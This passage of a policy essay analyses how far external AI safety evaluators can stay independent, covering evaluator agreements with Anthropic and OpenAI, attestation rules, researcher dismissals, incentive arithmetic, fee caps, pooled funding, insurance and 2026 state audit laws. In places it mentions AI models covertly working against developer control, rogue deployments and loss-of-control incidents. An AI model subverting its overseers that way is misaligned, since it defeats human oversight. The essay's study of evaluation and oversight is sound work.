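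A week later Anthropic announced its agreement with METR. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can dispute them publicly without revealing the redacted material. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who study alignment risks.

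These terms come close to what the letter asked for. METR had an established name, and Amodei had already promised publicly to give evaluators this kind of freedom, so Anthropic would have looked bad if METR had walked away and explained why. Economists who analyze bilateral dependence predict that an evaluator has the most power in those circumstances. Anthropic may also have trusted METR more after a year of working together.

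The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, doubt METR's independence because it has links to people who invest in Anthropic or work there. METR refuses money from AI companies, which resolves the concern about funding but not the one about personal ties. It has partly addressed that concern by disclosing some of the ties.

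Newer evaluators have much less freedom. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserved the right to comment on and approve their reports while they learn how its models work and build a relationship with the company. It is now developing three levels of access:

| Level | Access | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can publicly object |
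| Third | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as the second level |

METR is at the third level and SecureBio at the first. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. SecureBio therefore needs Anthropic's approval for its report while hoping to move up a level. This is the clearest example of the problem with short pilots, in which the evaluator has the most to gain from pleasing the developer when the developer can also block its report.

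The right to block a report also removes much of the reward for honesty. An evaluator that cares about informing the public may accept losing a client to get an important finding out. If the report is blocked, the evaluator may lose the client and the public still learns nothing. Letting evaluators publish after a fixed period, even without approval, would keep that reward while giving Anthropic time to correct beginners' mistakes.

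### Trade secrets and exclusive evaluators

Developers have real secrets to protect. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Both companies fear that embedded staff could take what they learn to a competitor. Outside organisations can also be easier to attack than a large developer. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

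The letter's signatories accept redactions for security and intellectual property, so the two sides mainly disagree about who decides what is secret and for how long. If the developer alone decides, it can cite security or intellectual property to remove an embarrassing fact, and outsiders will struggle to tell that redaction from a legitimate one.

Reuters reports two further ideas from the talks. One was to have the developer's employees observe embedded teams as they work, which might discourage theft but would make staff less willing to speak frankly to an evaluator. The other was to bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

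Suppose an evaluator earns $1 million a year from each of five developers for ordinary tests, and another $5 million from one of them for an embedded contract. That developer provides $6 million of the evaluator's $10 million in revenue, or 60%, up from 20% without the embedded contract. If an exclusivity rule also covered ordinary tests, the evaluator would lose the other $4 million, and the developer's share would rise to 100%.

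In the simple model without liability, the evaluator would not have enough reason to be honest at either share, even if exposure were certain, because a client that is sure to leave if displeased is worth more than all the others together. The same holds for an unpaid evaluator if access to one developer replaces access to all the others.

A large evaluator could avoid much of this if the rule applied only to individual staff. It could place one team at each developer and keep its client shares unchanged, although each team would still spend all its time with one client. A group of six deception specialists could not divide itself among five developers. If each developer wanted a team of that size, the field would need 30 specialists. Exclusivity would therefore favour large consulting firms over the small nonprofits that have done most of this work.

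Evaluators who work with several developers can also judge what is normal among them. METR's report on rogue deployments compared evidence from four companies, which an evaluator exclusive to one of them could not have done. Using separate teams that don't share confidential data would protect secrets with fewer drawbacks than exclusivity, though it would also make such comparisons harder.

The agreements announced so far do not require whole organisations to work exclusively for one developer. Accenture may work for other developers, and METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

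### OpenAI's agreements of 16 November

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The table draws on detailed accounts in ITPro and the newsletter thezvi, on Mother Jones for some of the restrictions, and on what Transluce and METR have disclosed about payment. A dash means that these sources give no details. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved part-way through training.

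| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Models' internal workings during training |
| Length | Four months | — | Six weeks | — |
| Access | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Selected models, tests, results and safety documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
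| Staff contact | Approved staff, or others through OpenAI | — | Approved researchers | — |
| Publication | Two reports, after redactions | Findings, after redactions | Findings, after redactions, but none on internal-only models | Some findings, though mainly for OpenAI's use |
| Payment | — | None, apart from free computing | No fee, but OpenAI covers computing | — |

METR's assessment covers one run of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many tasks and learns from rewards. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope was narrower than METR's proposal, which called for a broad survey of misbehaviour. Within the run, METR sets its own priorities. METR's second assessment, on model monitoring, depends on the two organisations agreeing on its scope.

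Under its two agreements of autumn 2026, METR can assess Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, but only one training run at OpenAI. METR's skills can't explain the difference, since it is the evaluator in both cases. OpenAI may have had less time to prepare, or been more worried about leaks after its dispute with three of its own researchers. Whatever the reason, the scope seems to have depended more on what each developer would allow than on METR's view of what a good assessment needs.

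Apollo's case is similar. In late September Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that evaluators needed access equivalent to an employee's, because tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which began much earlier. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published the next day, proposed that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. Seven weeks later Apollo got the method but not the access. It will test four claims:

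- training did not encourage models to subvert OpenAI's control
- rigorous testing does not bring out such behaviour
- models have not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any attempt

An honest assessment of any of these claims would be useful. Apollo will also list the questions it couldn't assess. But none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which thezvi considers the main job of an embedded evaluator.

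In an NPR report, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Its point about standards is fair, since almost nobody had done this work a year earlier. But Altman's promise of "employee-like access" was quite specific, and employees can normally read messages and speak to colleagues without asking.

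The prospect of deeper relationships also gives assessors something to lose. METR's second assessment still needs OpenAI's agreement. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow their pilot with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, with broader access to models and to information about release decisions. Transluce will probably be finishing its first report while OpenAI is deciding the details of the second stage. Neither METR nor Transluce takes a fee, so any pressure this creates comes from their dependence on OpenAI for access.

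Goodfire may have had the largest sum at stake. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. If that is correct, Goodfire has shown that it can refuse a large sum. But any evaluator that a developer might buy has a reason to stay on good terms with that developer, and a record of its fees won't show this. This matters less for Goodfire than it would for the others, because Goodfire mainly helps OpenAI's researchers repair models.

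Apollo Research announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It now offers a tool for monitoring AI agents. Income from the tool could make Apollo less dependent on any one developer, but it could increase that dependence if developers became major customers.

### Apollo's attestation rule

Apollo can't publish something it learned only from a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless Apollo establishes it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it (an "attestation" in the agreement). If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions.

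For example, suppose an engineer mentions that the system for monitoring models was switched off for a weekend. Apollo would first look for the gap in the records it is allowed to see. If it found the gap there, it could report it, subject to redactions. If it had no access to the relevant records, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm what the engineer said. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could tell readers that OpenAI had declined to confirm something relevant, but it could not tell them what the engineer had said.

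There are good reasons for such a rule. Employees can be wrong about work outside their own team, and a formal statement commits the company in a way that a casual remark does not. An evaluator that published gossip would soon lose its credibility. Apollo also got an important protection, which is that OpenAI cannot redact material simply because it is unfavourable.

The rule could even make silence harmful to OpenAI. If OpenAI confirmed every harmless fact and refused to confirm only the damaging ones, readers would learn to treat each refusal as bad news. But OpenAI may also refuse for legal reasons. California sued the company in the week OpenAI announced the agreements, alleging about 80 incidents involving a loss of control, and a cautious lawyer might advise against confirming even a fairly harmless fact. With enough such refusals, readers could no longer tell which ones concealed damaging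 facts.

A more serious problem is that OpenAI learns from a request for confirmation that somebody has talked. Without OpenAI's knowledge, Apollo may speak only to approved employees, so OpenAI could often guess who it was. An employee who reports a problem privately therefore can't rely on Apollo to keep it from OpenAI, even if Apollo never names them.

### Three dismissals and what employees will say

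Employees had a recent reason to worry about this because OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research during the Hugging Face investigation.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI accused them of passing material to an outside safety organisation, without naming the organisation or describing the material. In a later statement quoted in Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a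 high degree of trust.

The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He said that talking to METR was his job. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as believing that the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said that OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking the company's intellectual property. He denies leaking it, and the researchers' joint letter says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

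Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the three researchers shared. OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish those details, including the researchers' own privacy. The researchers also have an interest in how the public sees their dismissal. In both accounts, though, the dismissal concerned how they handled information, and at least two of the three link it to contact with outside evaluators.

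Whether OpenAI's account or the researchers' is correct, an employee is safest saying little to an evaluator. An employee's career can end over sharing the wrong document if OpenAI is right, or over doing the job well if the researchers are. The three researchers warned that their former colleagues had already become afraid to speak, but the researchers had left by then and could not easily measure this.

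Their letter also said OpenAI might stop working closely with outsiders. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Balesni feared the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. Instead, OpenAI signed an agreement with METR about six weeks later. Korbak nevertheless called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Balesni recalled that auditors were still negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access and scope the week he left, although Altman had already promised much more.

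The evaluators' letter asked for private conversations with staff, and METR proposed private interviews again on 14 October. But the letter asked for protection from retaliation for evaluators, not for the employees who talk to them. Private interviews would help those employees only if an evaluator could use what it heard without revealing who had said it. Under Apollo's agreement, Apollo can do this when it can find the same fact in OpenAI's records, so how much an employee can safely tell Apollo depends partly on which records OpenAI lets Apollo see.

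## Remedies that change who pays and who appoints

The agreements of autumn 2026 let each developer decide which evaluators to admit. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind recent laws on AI auditors, said in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that evaluators who sign contracts with the companies they examine can have a conflict of interest. Several governments are considering licences for independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that would check AI systems or developers. But developers would typically still select and pay the IVO that certifies them, according to *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law and AI. Licensing alone does not solve this problem. As the policy researcher Keller Scholl points out in *Don’t let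 independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, credit rating agencies also had government approval, and banks still took their business to whichever agency was more accommodating.

Other remedies change who pays the evaluator, who chooses it, or how easily a developer can drop it. Each affects different terms in the honest-reporting condition.

An unfavourable report has a chance *q* of losing the evaluator the displeased client and a chance *r* of losing it each of the others, and *A* is the value of access. A false report has a chance *p* of being exposed, in which case the evaluator pays damages *L* and loses a share *f* of its other clients. In the worked example, the evaluator had five clients worth 1 each, access worth 2 and no liability, and it needed a 115% chance of exposure, which is impossible.

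### Fee caps and other independence rules

Accountants already have rules about clients that provide more than 15% of a firm's fees. Under the international ethics code, a firm that exceeds this level for two years in a row with a listed company or similar client must consider having an outside accountant review its work before it issues the second year's audit opinion. After five years, it must normally resign. Under EU Regulation 537/2014, an auditor that exceeds 15% for three consecutive years must tell the client's audit committee, which can let it continue for at most two more years.

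Suppose five developers each pay an evaluator $1 million a year, or 20% of its revenue. To bring each share down to 15%, the evaluator needs total revenue of about $6.67 million, so at least a quarter must come from elsewhere. An evaluator with fewer frontier clients needs even more outside revenue:

| Equal frontier clients | Outside revenue needed, 10% cap | 15% cap | 25% cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
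| Five | 50% | 25% | None |
| Three | 70% | 55% | 25% |
| One | 90% | 85% | 75% |

Brundage and colleagues want audit firms to avoid depending on any one client for a material share of revenue, but they doubt that the usual 10% or 15% benchmarks suit such a small market and suggest that a higher threshold may be necessary. A higher threshold would, however, leave auditors more tempted to go easy on a large client. If access has no value, there is no liability and no other clients withdraw, the chance of exposure needed to offset that temptation is about 11% when the client supplies 10% of revenue, 18% at 15%, and 33% at 25%.

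Revenue from outside customers strengthens an evaluator's incentive to be honest if they would leave after a scandal but not after an honest report. In that case, the chance of exposure needed to keep the evaluator with five developers honest falls from 25% to 18%. But a bank might hire an evaluator because it has tested the model the bank uses. If losing one developer also meant losing a fifth of the outside revenue, the required chance would be about 24%, and if it meant losing all of that revenue, 47%. A cap should therefore count income that depends on access to a developer's models towards that developer's share. Revenue from work that needs no frontier developer's permission, such as checking how a hospital uses a publicly available model, would provide more protection.

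Fee caps also do not cover benefits other than fees. METR would comply with any cap despite its dependence on access, and Accenture would comply despite its other business with Anthropic.

To address some of these ties, Brundage and colleagues also propose that auditors keep assurance work strictly separate from consulting, disclose financial and advisory ties, and observe cooling-off periods when staff move between auditors and developers. Kalkar and colleagues would bar IVOs from selling advice or repairs to companies they evaluate. If these rules covered the whole corporate group, Accenture would have to choose between evaluating Claude and selling services built around it.

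The shortage of experts makes strict rules difficult to apply. Many specialists hold shares in frontier developers, so Brundage and colleagues would forbid lead auditors to hold shares in the company they audit but let other team members keep theirs if they disclose them. Recent employees of a developer could work as subcontractors on narrow technical questions. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a lead auditor might then lead in name only while a subcontractor does the real work. They suggest that requiring lead auditors to sign their findings could help, since signatures have improved financial audits.

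### Pooled fees and independent assignment

Kalkar and colleagues set out a system in which developers would pay for evaluations without choosing their evaluators. One body would license IVOs and review their work. A separately governed fund administrator within that body would collect the payments and assign the evaluations.

A law would require developers to pay into a fund in advance. Each developer's fee would depend on the expected amount of audit work, based on factors such as how many model families the developer has, how much they change, and how complex the evaluations are. A public body would approve the fees and the fund's budget, as the SEC does for the PCAOB.

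The administrator would divide the money into five accounts: evaluations, a protected reserve, shared methods and new entrants, public reporting, and administration. The reserve would pay for repeat tests and incident investigations, and neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto its use.

IVOs would bid for each evaluation by submitting a test plan. An allocation committee would check the bidders' skills and security before comparing prices. Its members would serve fixed terms and withdraw from decisions where they had a conflict of interest. If several IVOs qualified, the committee would rotate the work or hold a competition. The winner would be paid in stages, for example after collecting the data and after submitting the final report. It would not earn more for a favourable conclusion or for finding more failures.

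Under this design, a displeased developer can threaten much less of an evaluator's fee income, and other developers cannot punish a strict evaluator by hiring someone else. The design therefore lowers both *q* and *r*. Repeat tests raise *p*, as re-measurement did in Gujarat. Quality reviews would influence future assignments, so an exposed evaluator could lose work from every developer.

The evaluator would still value access for its own research. Suppose a developer can't affect the evaluator's assignments but has a 50% chance of withdrawing research access worth 2 after an unfavourable report. The evaluator's expected loss from honesty is then 1. If exposure of a dishonest report would end all five of its assignments, a 20% chance of exposure is enough to offset that loss, compared with 115% before.

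But this makes the evaluator dependent on the fund. A 10% chance of losing all five assignments has the same expected cost as a 50% chance of losing one, so even slight influence over the administrator could give developers back much of their old power. Kalkar and colleagues would exclude developers and IVOs from the administrator's governance. This is sensible, but developers could still lobby the public body that approves the budget or challenge the fees in court.

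Legal compulsion is especially important because the fund has few payers. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body funded mostly by industry in July 2026, according to Tech Trenches' critical commentary *The AI Regulator Funded by the Labs It Inspects*. His model was FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, which received $958.8 million of its $1.62 billion operating revenue in 2024 from member firms' regulatory fees. FINRA has thousands of member firms, so few of them could reduce its budget much by refusing to pay. A fund with five equal payers would lose 20% of its budget if one refused.

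Kalkar and colleagues also discuss Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's content decisions. Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust to support the board for six years, and separate trustees must agree before a board member's contract ends early. Meta therefore can't take back that money or dismiss a member by itself, but the board still depends on Meta for further contributions. An AI evaluation fund that relied on voluntary payments would have the same problem whenever its money ran low.

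Assigning evaluators also does less to limit developers' influence when few evaluators are qualified. Under the proposal, developers could not pick an IVO, but they could object to one because of a documented conflict or a gap in its qualifications. Most experts in the field have dealt with developers' staff before, so a developer will often find a genuine conflict to document. If only three teams were qualified and the developer got two excluded, it would in effect have chosen the third. The committee could reduce this problem by comparing the candidates' conflicts instead of treating every conflict as disqualifying.

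If only one team is qualified, independent appointment still prevents the developer from dismissing it, but the administrator may be unwilling to suspend it after a misleading report. If the team lost just one of its five assignments when exposed, the 20% in the example would rise to 100%. The rest of the design therefore depends on the account for training and new entrants. That account would take time to have any effect, and some of the proposal's supporters could benefit from it. Rumman Chowdhury, who co-wrote the proposal, heads Humane Intelligence, which could compete for the fund's money.

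### Donations and the interests of donors

Donations remove developers' fees from the condition but leave *A*, because an evaluator still needs access to developers' models. They also make the evaluator depend on its donors, and the ICML mapping of evaluators and funders found that a small group of funders repeatedly supports the field. An evaluator needs at least seven equal donors to keep each below 15% of its income.

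METR has become stricter about whose money it accepts. In an earlier post, Barnes wrote that METR was open to gifts from employees of AI labs, as long as these made up less than half its funding and did not come from senior decision-makers. METR now says it cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies or donations made at their direction. Such a rule would also need to cover former employees who still hold shares, because they have much the same financial interest in a favourable report.

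Other organisations combine donations with contracts. Epoch AI's *Support Us* says that most of its funding comes from grants and donations, but it also receives money from or has contracts with government agencies, large AI companies such as Google, and other organisations affected by AI. This gives Epoch more sources of income, although a donor who values its access to AI companies might give less if it lost its contracts with them.

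Some donors have invested in the developers themselves. In May 2021, Anthropic announced a $124 million funding round led by the technology investor Jaan Tallinn, and Dustin Moskovitz also invested. Both men have also funded work on AI safety. Moskovitz is a main funder of Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, which has invited proposals for research on AI evaluations. The announcement does not show what either man owns now.

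If a donor owned $1 billion of a developer's shares, an evaluation that lowered the company's value by 1% would cost the donor $10 million, or almost three quarters of the contributions METR received in 2024. People who fund AI safety may well care more about the findings than the loss, but an evaluator that relied on them for much of its income might still hesitate to upset them.

Donors may also push evaluators in the opposite direction. Someone who gives money because they think AI is extremely dangerous may be disappointed by a report that finds little danger. The honest-reporting condition then applies in reverse, because the evaluator may lose income by publishing a true but reassuring result. This pressure may not cancel out pressure from donors with shares, since an evaluator may have only one kind of donor.

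Evaluators could reduce both pressures by disclosing donors' stakes and asking for several years of funding at once. An endowment would reduce them further, but an evaluator that spends $20 million a year would need one of about $500 million at a 4% annual payout.

### Mandatory insurance

An insurer wants to know about dangers before it prices a developer's liability cover. AI Frontiers therefore proposes that governments require developers to buy liability insurance. Insurers would then lose their own capital if they underestimated the risk.

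Suppose a developer buys $300 million of cover for $24 million a year. An evaluator tells the insurer that the chance of a claim for the full amount is 2% a year, which implies expected claims of $6 million. If the true chance is 15%, expected claims are $45 million, and the insurer will lose an average of $21 million a year. An insurer that chooses the evaluator therefore has reason to replace one that is too lenient. Insurance lowers *q* in the condition because the evaluator's client then benefits from hearing bad news.

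*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) makes the most detailed case for this approach. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up, but the company did not fund the research. He concludes that insurance could make frontier developers more careful, but only if the law specifies the right cover. If a law required about $100 million of cover for many kinds of harm and allowed exclusions, he expects that insurers would compete to cover small claims and would exclude catastrophes.

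Trout would instead require the leading developers to buy at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophic risks, but insurers may not sell it. He estimates from conversations with people in the industry that a few companies might offer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover, at an annual price of about 6–10% of the maximum payout, but he expects the market to fail much above $500 million. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, citing the Financial Times, reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have already asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots.

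Even $2 billion of insurance would cover only 4% of a $50 billion disaster. The insurer would lose the same amount in that disaster as in one costing $2 billion, so it would have no financial reason to pay extra to prevent the larger one. Trout argues that this matters little because safety measures probably do not change much once potential losses are high enough. The argument seems plausible for measures that prevent both kinds of disaster, but less so for precautions against only the most extreme disasters.

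Investors could supply more capital through catastrophe bonds, according to AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*. They would put up collateral and receive regular payments from the developer, but would lose money if a defined AI catastrophe occurred. Many investors could share a loss too large for one insurer. They would still need someone they trusted to assess the risk, so the problem of appointing an independent evaluator would remain.

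Insurers also lack data. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, says in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that insurers can't see which AI models their customers use or check whether promised controls exist. It adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature. The Institute for Law and AI writes in a post that early cyber policies mostly covered data breaches, because state laws made companies report them while many other attacks stayed secret.

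When claims are rare, an insurer may take years to discover that an evaluator is lenient. After ten years without a disaster, a careful evaluator and a careless one will both seem to have been right. Insurance therefore gives the insurer a reason to want accurate evaluations before it has enough claims to tell which ones are accurate.

AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* proposes that the US government ask insurers what particular AI disasters would cost, as it already does for terrorist attacks. This would improve estimates of the damage, but not necessarily of how likely it is. Trout notes that insurers can also require precautions they can't price exactly. Some cyber insurers, for example, require customers to use a second proof of identity when logging in.

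An insurer with about five policyholders would also depend on a few clients, which is the problem insurance was meant to solve. Each developer would provide around 20% of the premiums, and an insurer competing for that business might accept a reassuring evaluation so it could offer a lower price. Large developers might avoid outside insurers by using a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Trout would bar developers from using captives to meet the requirement, since captives would do little to correct their parents' incentives.

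He thinks one specialised insurer would do more to prevent accidents than several competing ones. If an insurer pays to make a developer safer, a competitor can win that developer with a lower premium and benefit from the improvement without paying for it. A single insurer would also have no competitors to undercut, and so less reason to accept a reassuring evaluation. American Nuclear Insurers, which has a monopoly on some compulsory cover, employs nuclear engineers and bases its premiums partly on inspections of power plants. He prefers a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. If five developers shared claims equally, each would pay a fifth of the losses from a competitor's accident, so they would have reason to monitor one another.

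The same five developers would own the organisation that hired the evaluator. They would want accurate information about each other but might all prefer to keep it private. An insurer needs to know what an evaluator found but does not need to tell the public. Mandatory insurance would therefore help customers and regulators judge a model only if the law also required the insurer to publish the findings or at least the premium.

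An evaluator that worked only for this insurer would again have a single client, though this is less worrying than depending on one developer, provided the insurer wants accurate findings. Trout warns that a monopoly insurer may have less reason to raise safety standards if developers are liable only for falling below normal industry practice, because higher standards would expose its policyholders to more claims.

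### Longer contracts and public dismissals

Developers and evaluators could adopt some protections, such as longer contracts, without creating a fund or an insurer. Suppose an evaluator expects to work for a developer for five years at $1 million a year. If the developer can end the work after the first annual report, an unfavourable report puts the remaining $4 million in fees at risk. A five-year contract that the developer can't end early or renew would protect those fees.

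If the contract is renewable, the pressure returns as the contract nears its end. A ban on renewal avoids this, but the evaluator must then find its next client among a handful of companies that have probably read its reports. The ban therefore lowers *q* but not *r*.

A long contract must also guarantee access, or a developer could keep paying an evaluator while showing it less. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous embedded assessments, with terms agreed in advance to protect access and independence. By contrast, OpenAI's initial agreements with Transluce and Apollo last six weeks and four months respectively. Developers would still need a way to remove an evaluator that misreported, since a contract that no client could leave would reduce *f*. Someone outside both organisations should decide whether the evidence justifies ending the contract early.

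Another protection is to make developers explain why they dropped an evaluator. When an American public company changes auditor, it must normally announce the change within four business days and say whether the auditor resigned or was dismissed. It must also disclose certain disagreements with the auditor from the previous two financial years. The former auditor then writes a letter saying whether it agrees with this account, and the company files the letter publicly.

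A similar rule for AI evaluators would have to cover contracts that expire, because a developer that uses short pilots never needs to dismiss an evaluator. It would also have to cover large cuts in access or scope. Confidentiality agreements would need an exception that lets evaluators dispute the developer's explanation without revealing trade secrets.

If disclosure halved *q* in the worked example, the required chance of exposure would fall from 115% to 78%. But other developers might avoid an evaluator that had quarrelled publicly with a client. If this raised *r* from 0.2 to 0.3, the required chance would rise to 98%. An evaluator that expected this reaction might write a bland letter. Another weakness of the American rule is that a company must disclose certain disagreements but not its real motive for changing auditor. Under a similar rule, a developer could say that it wanted a fresh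 perspective.

The small size of the market helps here. Readers can't closely follow auditor changes at thousands of listed companies, but they could easily track every evaluator that five developers had dropped.

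## Remedies that secure access, add liability and enlarge supply

Developers and evaluators can agree on longer contracts on their own, but they can't create a right to evidence that outlasts the contract, and they have little reason to make evaluators liable to third parties harmed by a misleading report. Governments can create that right and impose that liability. Several American states passed laws on AI audits in 2026, but these laws mostly let developers choose their own auditors.

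### The audit laws of 2026

From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large frontier developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the Act. The Act's main requirement is to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how the developer assesses and limits catastrophic risks. A developer is large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, similar laws in California and New York do not require audits.

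The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to hire a third party each year to audit whether they follow their own frameworks, much as in Illinois. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to retain a licensed IVO to judge whether their precautions are adequate. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee. According to BillTrack50, the bill would override state laws on AI auditing, so it could replace the Illinois requirement.

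California's governor signed SB 813, according to the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) dates the signing to 9 September 2026. AI Frontiers, however, reported that the bill had failed, and described an older version that would have protected certified developers in court. The final law requires a state agency to set criteria for IVOs by 2028, but it does not require anyone to hire one.

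California passed AB 1405 at the same time. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell the AI audits it covers. The successive versions in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) show that legislators weakened one of its independence rules. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job, but only while they are working on the audit. It also has a general rule against conflicts of interest, though an auditor who hopes to join the client soon after the audit may not think that rule applies.

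Connecticut's law sets up a pilot in which the state may approve up to five IVOs. Kalkar and colleagues also list a Virginia law that orders a study of IVOs and an Ohio bill that would create a voluntary licence. The White House Accord, which six companies signed in September 2026, has no legal force.

The table compares the main measures. A dash means that the comparison gives no answer on that point.

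| | Audit required? | Who selects and pays? | Access guaranteed? | Retaliation barred? | Who is liable? | Start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, yearly | Developer selects and may pay | Yes, to necessary materials | For developers' safety staff, not auditors | Developer, up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation | January 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | Yes, yearly | Developer selects and may pay | Yes, including staff and systems | — | Developer, up to $1 million per violation per day | One year after enactment |
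| FRONTIER Act: IVO | Yes, with reports at least every six months | Developer selects and would typically pay | Yes, including staff and systems | — | IVO can lose its licence | One year after the first licensed IVO has capacity |
| California SB 813 | No | Assessed party may pay | No | No | No new liability, but IVO can lose its designation | Criteria due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | No | — | — | For auditors' own staff | Auditor can lose its registration | January 2029 |
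| Connecticut pilot | — | Developer would typically select and pay | — | — | Developer, though certification helps its defence | Law passed in 2026 |
| White House Accord | No, a voluntary pledge | — | No legal right | No legal protection | Nobody, under the accord itself | Signed September 2026 |

### What the laws leave to developers

An auditor in Illinois can do honest work and still tell the public little about safety. The Act lists ten subjects that a framework must cover but does not set a required level of safety, so a developer could pass the audit by writing an undemanding framework and following it.

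The FRONTIER Act's IVOs would have to judge whether the framework itself is adequate. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This question is more useful, but it gives a lenient IVO far more discretion, because honest experts could disagree widely about the answer.

Illinois bars developers from making an auditor's payment depend on the audit's result, and from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The General Assembly did not define "financial interest". If it means only owning shares, Accenture could audit Anthropic despite their joint business group, but a broader reading might rule Accenture out. Under either reading, a developer can hire a different auditor the next year.

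It also matters who receives the audit report and when. In Illinois the auditor delivers its report to the developer, which then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state agency and attorney general are entitled only to a redacted version. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would send its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time. The developer would then have less opportunity to negotiate over wording, although it could still discuss drafts with the IVO beforehand if the rules allowed it. The IVO would also have to describe any important limit on its access.

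The Illinois Act protects safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but it does not list the auditor among the recipients. General whistleblower law may fill some of this gap, but after the dismissals at OpenAI, an employee would want clearer protection before speaking to an outsider. The Act also gives the auditor access to "materials" without mentioning staff interviews, whereas the FRONTIER Act explicitly mentions personnel and systems.

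The penalties in Illinois are small. A first fine of $1 million would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer the Illinois Act treats as large. The FRONTIER Act would count each day of a continuing violation separately, so a developer that refused a compliance audit for a year could be fined up to $365 million.

### Access that outlasts the contract

In Illinois, the auditor a developer has hired can demand evidence. This stops the developer from hiding records during the audit, but the right ends when the developer hires someone else. The rule therefore hardly changes *A*, the access that an evaluator loses along with the client. To reduce *A*, the law must let the evaluator keep its access whether or not the developer wants to rehire it.

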